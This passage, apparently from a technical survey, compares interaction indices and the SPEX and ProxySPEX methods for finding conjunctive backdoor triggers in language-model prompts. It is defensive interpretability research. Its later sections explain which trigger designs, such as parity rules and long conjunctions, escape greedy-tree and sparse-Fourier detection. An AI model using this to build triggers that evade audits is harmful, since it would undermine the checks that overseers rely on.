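The best competing method in every case used random masks. Extra computing time doesn't explain why greedy selection did better, since on correct predictions by CLIP ViT-L/14 it needed 1,736 runs per image, compared with 1,536 for the closest competing method and 5,000 for another.

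Chen and colleagues predicted that LiMA's advantage would grow as interactions between regions became more complex. The large leads on misclassified images fit this prediction, since sudden drops are more common there, but the Florence-2 results don't. On the detection benchmark, greedy selection beat RISE, a random-mask method, by 0.078 for Grounding DINO but by only 0.020 for Florence-2, whose regions seem to depend more on one another. One possible reason for the difference is that some interactions are harmful and others are helpful. Greedy selection can easily leave out a region that lowers the score, but it can't easily find several regions that raise the score only when combined.

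PhaseWin's failures roughly indicate how often early gains are misleading. On correctly classified images, it kept about 95 per cent of greedy selection's insertion score with about half as many runs. But across 27,000 comparisons on the three classifiers, it scored more than ten points below greedy selection (on a scale of 100) in 13.1 per cent of cases, and these accounted for 53.7 per cent of greedy selection's total advantage. The proportion of such cases ranged from 7.7 per cent for ResNet-101 to 20.1 per cent for CLIP RN101. Gu and colleagues say that early rankings are unstable in these images, so a region's first score does not reliably predict what it contributes later.

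They attribute the shortfalls to the way the images were divided into regions. In the three images with the largest shortfalls, the original division had split the evidence into small fragments, and using fewer, larger regions nearly closed the gap. Splitting evidence can create a conjunction, because several fragments may have to be visible before the network responds. Merging them turns the conjunction back into a single feature, which greedy selection can find. The 13.1 per cent is the share of images on which a shortcut did much worse than the full greedy search, not a failure rate for greedy selection itself. Nobody knows how far the full search was from the best possible set.

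### Why insertion scores say little about rare conjunctions

The insertion score favours greedy selection because the score averages f over every stage of the run, and greedy selection chooses regions to raise f, along with its dual, as much as possible at each stage. Gu and colleagues give this as a main reason for greedy selection's success.

Greedy selection loses its lead on μ-fidelity, which measures how well the importance assigned to features matches the drop in the score when they are masked. For correct predictions by CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy selection had a μ-fidelity of 0.174, while a gradient method with an insertion score of only 0.421 had 0.189. Chen and colleagues caution that μ-fidelity may not fully capture the quality of an attribution, because a network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs. The objection is fair, particularly for conjunctions, but it leaves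 the insertion score as the main evidence for greedy selection.

An ordering can have a high insertion score even if its first picks miss the trigger. In the 20-token prompt, the best order puts the three keys first and scores 1.10. Forward greedy selection on f puts all three decoys first and still scores 0.99, or 90 per cent of the best, while a random order scores 0.43 on average. Greedy selection scores well because it has found all the keys and decoys by the sixth token, so the remaining 14 steps count at the full value of 1.24. If the prompt had 1,000 tokens, with the same keys and decoys, greedy selection would reach 99.8 per cent of the best score, even though its first three picks would still contain no keys.

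Averaging over images also hides rare failures. The tests on correct predictions used 5,000 ordinary photographs for each classifier, so scoring 0 instead of 1 on five of them would lower the average by only 0.001. A planted trigger would not affect the average unless some of the photographs contained it.

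## Interaction indices and the scores they give a conjunction

An interaction index scores a group of features for their joint effect. This measures how much of the behaviour depends on the features acting together, which an ordering of features, like the ones behind insertion scores, doesn't show. Researchers have proposed several indices, and they give different scores to the same conjunctive trigger.

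### The Möbius coefficient

Most of these indices are weighted sums of one quantity. The Möbius coefficient a(S) is the part of f that belongs to the set S and to none of its smaller subsets:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × f(L), where the sum runs over every subset L of S

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For the three keys of the 20-token prompt, the coefficient is the score of all three, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single keys. This is 1.00 − 3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.85, the weight of the three-key conjunction in the original formula for f. Each key has a coefficient of 0.05, each decoy has 0.08, and every other set has 0. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S gives f(S), so no information is lost.

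*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) computes the coefficients for the "never fails" review discussed earlier, using the language model BERT. "Never" and "fails" had strongly negative coefficients individually, but the pair had a strongly positive one, which single-word scores don't show.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The best-known single-feature scores average a feature's marginal gain over many sets. For the Shapley value, the features join one at a time in random order, and feature i's score is its average gain at the moment it joins:

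φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], where the sum runs over every S without i

The Banzhaf value gives all these sets the same weight:

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

In a pure conjunction of three keys, adding a key raises the output by 1 only if the other two are already present. The key comes last of the three in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Both other keys are present in a quarter of all sets, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. In general, the Shapley value divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its set, while the Banzhaf value gives each feature in a set of t features a share of 1/2^(t−1).

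Both values satisfy three axioms. Linearity means the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means interchangeable features get equal scores, and the dummy axiom means a feature with no effect gets 0. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies these three axioms and efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to f(N) − f(∅).

The Banzhaf value instead satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. Merging two of the three keys leaves a two-key conjunction, in which the merged key has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, the sum of the two keys' original values of 1/4 each. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two keys' original Shapley values added up to 2/3. Shapley values may therefore give a word different totals depending on whether it is one token or two.

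For long triggers, the Shapley value separates keys from decoys better than the Banzhaf value does. A key's Banzhaf value is its expected gain under random masking with p = 1/2, which, as shown earlier, falls below a decoy's 0.08 once the trigger has six keys. Even with ten keys, each key's Shapley value would be 0.05 + 0.85/10 = 0.135. The Shapley value weights every set size equally, so it gives nearly complete inputs more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

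With three keys, each has a Shapley value of 0.33, four times a decoy's. The keys can therefore be identified from single-feature scores, but those scores don't show that each key is harmless alone, because each would also score 0.33 in the additive model described earlier.

### Indices that score groups

To score a group S, most indices start from the same alternating sum as the Möbius coefficient, but compute it with some other features L present throughout. Write this as Δ_S f(L). For a pair,

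Δ_ij f(L) = f(L ∪ {i, j}) − f(L ∪ {i}) − f(L ∪ {j}) + f(L)

This is how much more i adds when j is present than when j is absent. The indices differ in how they average over the contexts L.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens studied in 1999, is

I(S) = Σ [|L|! (n − |L| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S f(L), where the sum runs over every L that shares no feature with S

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains that these weights come from merging the group into a single player and letting the players join in random order. In the three-key conjunction, Δ_ij is 1 if the third key is present and 0 otherwise. The third key joins before the merged pair half the time, so each pair scores 1/2.

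The index's distinguishing axiom is the recursive axiom, which requires the score of a pair i and j to equal i's score when j is always present minus i's score when j is always absent. If one of the three keys is always present, the other two form a two-key conjunction and each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If that key is always absent, their values are 0, so each pair scores 1/2. The index doesn't satisfy efficiency when group scores are included in the total, since the three pairs alone add up to 3/2 although f only rises to 1. The Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all contexts equally, also gives each pair 1/2.

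Dhamdhere and colleagues restored efficiency with the Shapley–Taylor index, for which one chooses a maximum group size k in advance. Groups smaller than k get their Möbius coefficients. For groups of exactly k features,

I_k(S) = (k/n) × Σ Δ_S f(L) / C(n − 1, |L|)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The distinguishing axiom, interaction distribution, says that a pure conjunction contributes nothing to groups that are smaller than both k and the conjunction itself. Its whole effect must then go to groups of k keys, in equal shares. With k = 2, each of the three pairs gets 1/3 and each key gets 0.

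Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, treat the scores as a simplified model of f. The model's prediction for a set is the sum of the scores of all the groups it contains, up to size k. They choose the scores by weighted least squares, with a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)] for sets of size s, and require an exact fit for the empty and full inputs. The solution is

E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × C(k, |S|) × Σ [C(|R| − 1, k) / C(|R| + k − 1, k + |S|)] × a(R)

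where the sum runs over every R that contains S and has more than k features. Faith-Shap's distinguishing axiom is faithfulness, the requirement that the scores be the best fit of this kind. With k = 2 and three keys, a pair gets 2/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/2, and a key gets −1/3 × 2 × 1/4 = −1/6.

The table gives all the scores for the pure three-key conjunction. A dash means that the index doesn't score groups of that size.

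| Index | Each key | Each pair | All three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | – |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |

### When the cap is smaller than the trigger

An index capped at pairs has no term for the joint effect of three keys, so it spreads the effect over smaller groups. As a side effect, Faith-Shap gives single keys negative scores. It predicts −1/6 for one key, 1/6 for two and 1 for three, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Shapley–Taylor predicts 0, 1/3 and 1. The negative scores improve the fit, since the squared errors over the six sets of one or two keys add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor.

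These scores are easy to misread, however. In the 20-token prompt, Faith-Shap with k = 2 gives each key −0.09, which a reader might take to mean that the keys suppress the behaviour. Shapley–Taylor gives each key 0.05, which is exactly its leak. This score is more useful for judging whether a key is harmless alone, but it is the same gain that forward greedy selection measures at its first step.

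Raising the cap to three solves the problem for this trigger. Both indices then give 0.05 to each key, 0 to each pair of keys and 0.85 to the triple. The Shapley interaction index has no cap, so its pair scores stay at 0.425.

The longer the trigger, the lower each pair of keys scores. In a pure conjunction of ten keys, a pair scores 0.11 on the Shapley interaction index, 0.05 on Faith-Shap with k = 2 and 0.02 on Shapley–Taylor with k = 2. In a trained network, scores this small could be hard to tell from noise.

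The spread also makes different rules look alike. The next table compares four rules for three keys, and each rule gives the full set a score of 1. By symmetry and efficiency, every key has a Shapley value of 1/3 under all four rules.

| Rule | Shapley interaction: pair | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2: key, pair | Faith-Shap, k = 2: key, pair | Möbius: key, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three keys required | 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
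| Any two are enough | 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1, −2 |
| Any one is enough | −1/2 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Each key adds a third | 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving pairs a score of zero under the any-two rule, which depends entirely on combinations. With k = 2, their own index gives each pair 1/3, but it gives the all-keys rule exactly the same scores, even though deleting a single key disarms only the all-keys rule. Faith-Shap gives those two rules different scores, but it scores the any-two rule the same as the additive rule. The Möbius coefficients, which include one for the triple, are different for each of the four rules.

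### Keys that cancel and keys that block

The exactly-one rule has the score A + F − 2AF. In a prompt that contains both keys, each key has a Möbius coefficient of 1 and the pair has −2. The Shapley value divides the −2 equally between the keys, which leaves each with 1 − 1 = 0. The Banzhaf values are also 0, because adding a key raises the score by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, and the two cases cancel. A ranking by Shapley values would therefore place both keys among the inert tokens, although either can set off the behaviour alone.

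The pair's score is −2 on every group index here, since no larger group has any effect. The two keys aren't redundant, even though the score is negative. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual reading of the sign, in which positive means that features complement each other and negative means that they are redundant. If either key were enough and both together did no more, the pair would score −1.

A blocker can also make a pair score ambiguous. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) works through a case with two keys and a blocker, where the keys' joint effect is 1 without the blocker and 0 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 1/2, which is also the score of every pair in the three-key conjunction. The other pairs distinguish the two cases, because a key and the blocker score −1/2.

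*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that one signed number per pair can't represent all these relationships. It proposes three numbers per feature, based on the feature's marginal gains in different contexts. The unique part is the feature's smallest gain, the redundant part is its gain on its own minus its smallest gain, and the synergistic part is its largest gain minus its gain on its own.

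For the 20-token score, this gives a key the values 0.05, 0 and 0.85, and a decoy 0.08, 0 and 0. The profile shows that a key adds little alone and much in combination with other features. Because the score for this prompt has increasing returns, a feature's smallest gain is its gain alone and its largest is its leave-one-out score, so 42 runs are enough to compute every feature's profile. In general, finding the smallest and largest gains requires trying every context.

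The profile still doesn't show which features act together, and it is the same for the all-keys rule and the any-two rule. Aghilar and colleagues' theorem against pair scores is also narrower than their argument. It concerns a function whose entire effect belongs to three features jointly, and they point out that Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give its pairs a score of zero. That is true if the cap is three or more, but the effect then appears in the triple's score, so the theorem is an objection to reading only the pairs.

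### Why the indices disagree

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the indices disagree even about the sign. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each worker adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair of workers subtracts 0.1 because they may not cooperate.

The joint effect of two people depends on who else is present. With nobody else present, they achieve nothing separately and 1.9 together, so their joint effect is 1.9. With one other person it is −1.1, and with two or more others it is −0.1. The table shows the weight each index gives to the case with nobody else present and the resulting score for a pair.

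| Index | Weight on the pair alone | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 18% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 4.5% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | −0.11 |

All four indices are correct averages of the same effects, even though they disagree. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights of such an index express an assumption about which sets of features are likely or relevant. On this view, the statement "these two features interact positively" is incomplete without the name of the index. Shapley–Taylor's emphasis on small sets is an advantage for learning what keys do in a nearly empty prompt, but a drawback for a long prompt that is mostly intact.

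Another reply is that the indices agree when the cap is high enough. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and a capped version of the Shapley interaction index all become the Möbius coefficients when the cap equals the number of features. For Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, the cap only has to reach the size of the largest group with a nonzero coefficient, which is why a cap of three was enough for the three-key trigger.

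The Möbius coefficients can be hard to read, though, when a prompt contains spare keys. If each of three keys occurs twice, 27 coefficients are nonzero, for sets of three to six tokens. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) deals with redundancy by splitting the score into an AND part and an OR part, and computing the OR part's coefficients on a reversed function, much like the dual described earlier. The rule "any one of three keys is enough" then needs one OR term instead of seven conjunctions. But ordinary Möbius coefficients can represent any function, so the scores alone don't determine the split.

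### How the choice of masking changes the scores

An interaction index describes f, which depends on the values that replace masked features. Suppose a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The input to explain is 1, 1, 1. If masking replaces a feature with 0, keeping any single feature gives an output of 1, and the Möbius coefficients are 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple.

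Now suppose masking replaces a feature with a random 0 or 1 and averages the results, as Aghilar and colleagues do. The average output is 1/2 until all three features are kept, when it rises to 1. The only nonzero coefficients are the constant 1/2 for the empty set and 1/2 for the triple. The choice of filler therefore determines whether the same network on the same input looks like a one-feature trigger or a pure three-key conjunction.

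Such a complete reversal may be unusual. Aghilar and colleagues compared two ways of drawing random replacements on small artificial problems and found that feature rankings stayed stable. The unique part changed by 0.02 on average, and the other two parts by about 0.10. But both fillers were random draws, so this was a mild test. For a trigger made of specific words, most neutral fillers should break the conjunction in the same way, unless length or format is one of the keys. Repeating the calculation with a second filler is an easy check.

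The choice of how to mask a word matters more when comparing published results. Dhamdhere and colleagues mask a word in a film review by setting its internal representation to zero, while Tsai and colleagues delete it. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, replace it with the token that normally pads short inputs. Each method gives a different value function, so their scores may differ because of the masking rather than the models.

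Singhvi and colleagues used pair scores to study idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. In BERT, tokens from the same expression interacted more strongly than other pairs at the same distance. In GPT-2, this was true mainly when the tokens were further from each other and from the word being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues approximated the Shapley–Taylor index by removing one or both tokens from an otherwise complete sentence. This gives every pair of keys in a pure conjunction a score of 1, however many keys there are, because the rest of the trigger is always present. But they discard the sign, so the score can't distinguish a conjunction from redundancy.

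### The cost of scoring every group

Kang and colleagues point out in *SPEX* that the number of groups of up to d features among n features grows roughly as n^d. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Computing each score exactly may also require averaging over exponentially many contexts.

Screening the features first can reduce the number of model runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a single-feature method to select a few influential words, and computed interactions only among those. In the 20-token prompt, 21 runs give the leave-one-out scores, which identify the three keys, and eight more give every Möbius coefficient for those keys. But the result depends on the screen. If forward greedy selection had chosen the three tokens, they would have been decoys, and the eight runs would have shown no interaction among them.

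Another way is to estimate the scores from a sample of maskings. For 15-word film reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 model runs to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores to a set accuracy, compared with 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Trying every masking would take 32,768 runs. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method rather than the index.

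*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that difference. Its method, ProxySHAP, runs the network on random maskings, trains decision trees to predict the resulting scores, and calculates the chosen index exactly for the trees. It can then use the trees' remaining errors to correct the result. On 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators, including ProxySPEX, whether the network was run few or many times.

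The correction is hard to use for large groups. For groups of up to k features in an input of n features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the second condition requires far more than a million runs.

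Without the correction, a group scores zero unless all its features appear on the same path through some tree, so the trees have to learn the trigger. ProxySHAP's sampling helps because it draws all set sizes equally often. A ten-key trigger is then complete in one in 11 maskings, compared with one in 1,024 when each token has an even chance of being kept. But the usual algorithms grow trees greedily, choosing the split that most improves the prediction. Under the exactly-one rule, knowing whether one key is present doesn't help predict the score, so these algorithms have no basis for choosing either key for the first split.

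Estimating Möbius coefficients directly is also sensitive to noise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding the few large coefficients failed in practice because the calculation amplifies small errors in the scores. Calculating the coefficient of a set of t features requires adding and subtracting 2^t scores. If the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the coefficient's error is 2^(t/2) times as large, or about 2.8 times for three features and 32 times for ten.

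## Finding high-order interactions in long inputs

A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains more than 8 trillion groups of five, so no method that scores every group can find a five-key trigger in it. Two newer methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, instead assume that only a few groups have a large effect and work out which ones from the network's scores on thousands of masks.

### The Fourier transform over masks

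Both methods replace Möbius coefficients with Fourier coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a group of features U is

c(U) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ U| × f(S), where the sum runs over every set S of kept features

The sign in front of f(S) is positive if S contains an even number of U's features and negative if it contains an odd number. For any non-empty group U, c(U) is therefore half the difference between the average score when an even number of U's features are present and the average score when an odd number are. The coefficient of the empty group is the average score over all masks. Multiplying each c(U) by the same sign and summing over all groups U gives back f(S), so no information is lost.

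Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform for SPEX because, unlike the Möbius transform, it doesn't amplify noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so independent errors in the scores partly cancel, however large the group is.

Let f be a pure conjunction of k keys, equal to 1 when every key is present and 0 otherwise. For each key i, let σᵢ be −1 if the key is present and +1 if it is masked. Then (1 − σᵢ)/2 is 1 for a present key and 0 for a masked one, so f is the product of these k factors. Expanding the product gives one Fourier term for every subset of the keys, with coefficient 2^(−k) if the subset has an even number of keys and −2^(−k) if it has an odd number.

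In the 20-token prompt, only 11 of the 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients are nonzero. The coefficient is 0.30 for the empty group, −0.13 for each key, −0.04 for each decoy, 0.11 for each pair of keys and −0.11 for all three keys together.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX looks for the few large coefficients in four steps.

1. *Coded masks.* SPEX gives every feature a random label of eight bits. It then builds 256 masks, one for each possible eight-bit string, and keeps a feature if its label and the string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A small Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of many groups, a mixing that engineers call aliasing. Because nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain only one large coefficient. In the 20-token prompt, all 11 nonzero coefficients land in different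 bins 87 per cent of the time.
2. *Shifts.* Such a bin gives the size of the coefficient but not the group it belongs to. SPEX therefore runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of features flipped, so that masked ones become present and present ones masked. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped features. Each shift therefore answers one yes-or-no question about the group.
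3. *Decoding.* Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 features. SPEX needs only 55, because it takes the flipped sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. The signs then form a message that names the group, and a standard decoder can read it even if some signs are wrong. With the setting that Kang and colleagues use, success is guaranteed if the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.
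4. *Message passing.* Two large coefficients sometimes share a bin, so SPEX uses three independent sets of labels. When it decodes a coefficient in one, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bins in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this until it finds nothing new.

SPEX adapts an algorithm that Li and colleagues published in 2014 for functions with few large Fourier coefficients. *Learning to Understand*, by Kang and colleagues, uses similar message passing to find Möbius coefficients. It also draws on group testing, which was first described as a way to find infected soldiers with fewer tests by pooling their blood samples.

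The number of network runs is the number of label sets, times the number of bins, times one more than the number of shifts. For 1,000 features, that is 3 × 256 × 56, or 43,008 runs. For 20 features it is 21,504, and for 14 or fewer, trying every mask takes fewer runs. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the input, and they can all be done in parallel because no mask depends on an earlier result.

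Long conjunctions violate the assumption that only a few coefficients are large. A pure conjunction of ten keys has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, one for each group of keys. With 256 bins, every bin that contains any of these coefficients contains at least four, so the decoder has no isolated coefficient to start from. Separating them would require at least 1,024 bins, or 172,032 runs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. It would also require a stronger code, since 386 of the groups have more than five keys.

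### How faithful the results are on long inputs

SPEX produces a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the network's score for any mask. Kang and colleagues tested the surrogate on 10,000 new random masks per input and measured its faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the network's scores that it explains. The inputs were film reviews, rated by the small language model DistilBERT, and questions from two question-answering benchmarks, DROP and HotpotQA, answered by the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods, which give each feature a single score.

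| Input | Number of features | SPEX | Best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (words) | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

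Interactions matter in these tasks, although the advantage is smaller for long inputs. In the longest reviews, SPEX needed an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, an index that lists every group of up to four sentences scored 0.84, almost as high as SPEX, but such indices are infeasible for long inputs.

A high R² doesn't rule out a long trigger. In the 20-token prompt, the best additive surrogate has an R² of only 0.56, so the missing interaction is obvious. If the trigger instead had ten keys, with the same leak, three decoys and joint effect of 0.85, the best additive surrogate would have an R² of 0.94. It would predict a score of 0.75 for the full prompt, whose true score is 1.59, but random masks so rarely contain all ten keys that this error barely lowers R².

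Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's ten strongest interactions in HotpotQA with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX's interactions overlapped more with those sentences than did interactions from two indices capped at three sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations were a flat list, with no record of how the marked sentences combine. The comparison therefore tests whether SPEX finds the right sentences but not whether it finds the right interactions between them.

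Changing the input is a more direct test. Kang and colleagues gave Llama a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence adds that pulling it may cause strain "as you haven't yet stretched". The model answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave many words in that sentence negative scores and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. This confirms that the sentence misled the model, but not that those three words did so jointly.

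### How ProxySPEX uses decision trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it learns the surrogate from ordinary random masks, in which each feature has an even chance of being kept. It fits the scores with gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees added one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each branching point in a tree depends on whether one particular feature is present.

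ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working from the leaves to the root. At a node that splits on feature i, let v and w be a group's coefficients on the "masked" and "present" branches. The group's coefficient at that node is (v + w)/2, and the coefficient of the group with i added is (v − w)/2.

One tree for the two-key conjunction of "amber" and "falcon" first checks for "amber" and predicts 0 if the word is masked. Otherwise it checks for "falcon" and predicts 1 if that word is present and 0 if not. The "falcon" split has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for "falcon". Combining these with the zeros from the branch where "amber" is masked gives 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each word and 1/4 for the pair, which are the correct values for the conjunction.

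Finally, ProxySPEX discards the small coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to keep the surrogate's faithfulness. The remaining ones can be converted into any of the interaction indices described earlier. For a Möbius coefficient, the conversion is

a(U) = (−2)^|U| × Σ c(V), where the sum runs over every group V that contains U

For a group of ten features, this multiplies any error in the sum by 1,024, so some of the noise problem returns when estimating the joint effect of a large group.

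Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. They used DistilBERT for the reviews, Llama models for DROP and HotpotQA, and CLIP for the photographs. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than an additive surrogate, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. On the reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs, but it was only about three times as fast with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP.

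### When large interactions come with their subsets

ProxySPEX relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets do too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate (DSR). For the m largest coefficients,

DSR = (1/m) × Σ (share of U's features that can be dropped, one at a time, to leave a group that is also among the m largest), where the sum runs over the m groups U

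The empty group always scores 1. If the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three groups score 1. {1, 3} scores 1/2, because dropping feature 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but dropping feature 1 leaves {3}, which isn't. The DSR is the average score, 3.5/4, or 0.875.

On 20 samples from the review and photograph tasks, Butler and colleagues found a DSR above 80 per cent for every m they tried. They also found that nearly all of the large groups can be built up one feature at a time through other large groups. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list, fell somewhat as m grew.

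The next table gives the Fourier coefficients for three rules with three keys, and the DSR over each rule's nonzero coefficients. The last rule is a parity, which depends only on whether the number of keys present is odd or even. With two keys, parity is the exactly-one rule discussed earlier.

| The behaviour appears when | Empty group | Each key | Each pair | All three | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
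| all three keys are present | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1.0 |
| at least two keys are present | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| an odd number of keys is present | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 0.5 |

A pure conjunction is perfectly hierarchical even though its keys have no leak. This is because a key's Fourier coefficient averages over random contexts, some of which contain all the other keys. The two-of-three rule has a DSR of 0.8 although none of its pairs has a nonzero coefficient, so a DSR just above 0.8 doesn't rule out exceptions to the hierarchy.

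These measurements come from ordinary reviews and photographs, and from coefficients that SPEX itself recovered, so they don't show that a trigger designed to avoid detection would be hierarchical. An attacker could choose a rule like parity, in which no smaller group has any effect on average.

Simpler tests can expose such a rule, though. If adding a feature never lowers the score, every key has a positive average gain and therefore a nonzero coefficient of its own. To hide all the single coefficients, the attacker needs keys that sometimes switch the behaviour off. For example, when the prompt contains three keys, removing any one of them stops the odd-number behaviour, so 20 leave-one-out tests on a 20-token prompt find the whole trigger.

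### What greedily grown trees can learn

The usual tree-growing algorithms are greedy, so ProxySPEX avoids listing groups by using greedy selection inside its surrogate. It therefore has some of greedy selection's weaknesses.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out which functions these trees can learn from random yes-or-no features. The key condition is the merged-staircase property, which holds if one can order the groups of features with nonzero coefficients so that each group adds at most one new feature. A conjunction has this property because one can list the single keys first, then the pairs and so on. Parity doesn't, because its only nonempty group introduces all the keys at once.

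The number of masks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features if the property holds and no coefficients happen to cancel, but exponentially if the property fails. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and follows the exactly-one rule, and a greedy tree learns from 10,000 random masks. Tan and colleagues' bound implies at most about a 3 per cent chance that the tree checks either key when it predicts the score of a given mask. The masks contain the necessary information, because the best possible tree would learn the rule from far fewer of them, but that tree is difficult to find.

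These theorems cover single trees and random forests but not the boosted trees in ProxySPEX. Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features, in which no smaller group had an effect, and found that they also did poorly. By contrast, a parity of up to five keys is the easiest case for SPEX's decoder, because it has only one large coefficient besides the average.

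For a conjunction, the first branching point is the hardest. In a pure conjunction of k keys, the squared correlation between one key and the score is 1/(2^k − 1). With three keys, this is 1/7 for the first key, 1/3 for the second once the tree has branched on the first, and 1 for the third. With ten keys, it is 1/1,023 for the first key.

Syrgkanis and Zampetakis (2020), in *Estimation and Inference with Trees and Forests in High Dimensions*, connect this to diminishing returns. They prove that greedily grown trees learn well if branching on other features first never increases the variance a feature explains by more than a factor of C. If returns diminish, C is 1. In a pure conjunction, each key explains twice as much variance as the one before, so C is 2^(k−1), which is 4 for three keys and 512 for ten. Their error bound grows in proportion to C, so the guarantee is useful for short conjunctions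 but very weak for long ones.

### How long conjunctions fade

The largest budget that Butler and colleagues tested works out to about 27,700 masks for a 400-word review. With a ten-key trigger, only about 27 of these masks, or one in 1,024, would leave every key unmasked. Those 27 would be enough to identify the keys if nothing else affected the score, because every key is unmasked in all 27, while an ordinary word is unmasked in about half of them. But real scores also depend on many other words. In a pure ten-key conjunction, leaving a given key unmasked raises the average score by only 0.002. If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 0.16, chance alone typically produces differences that large between two halves of the masks.

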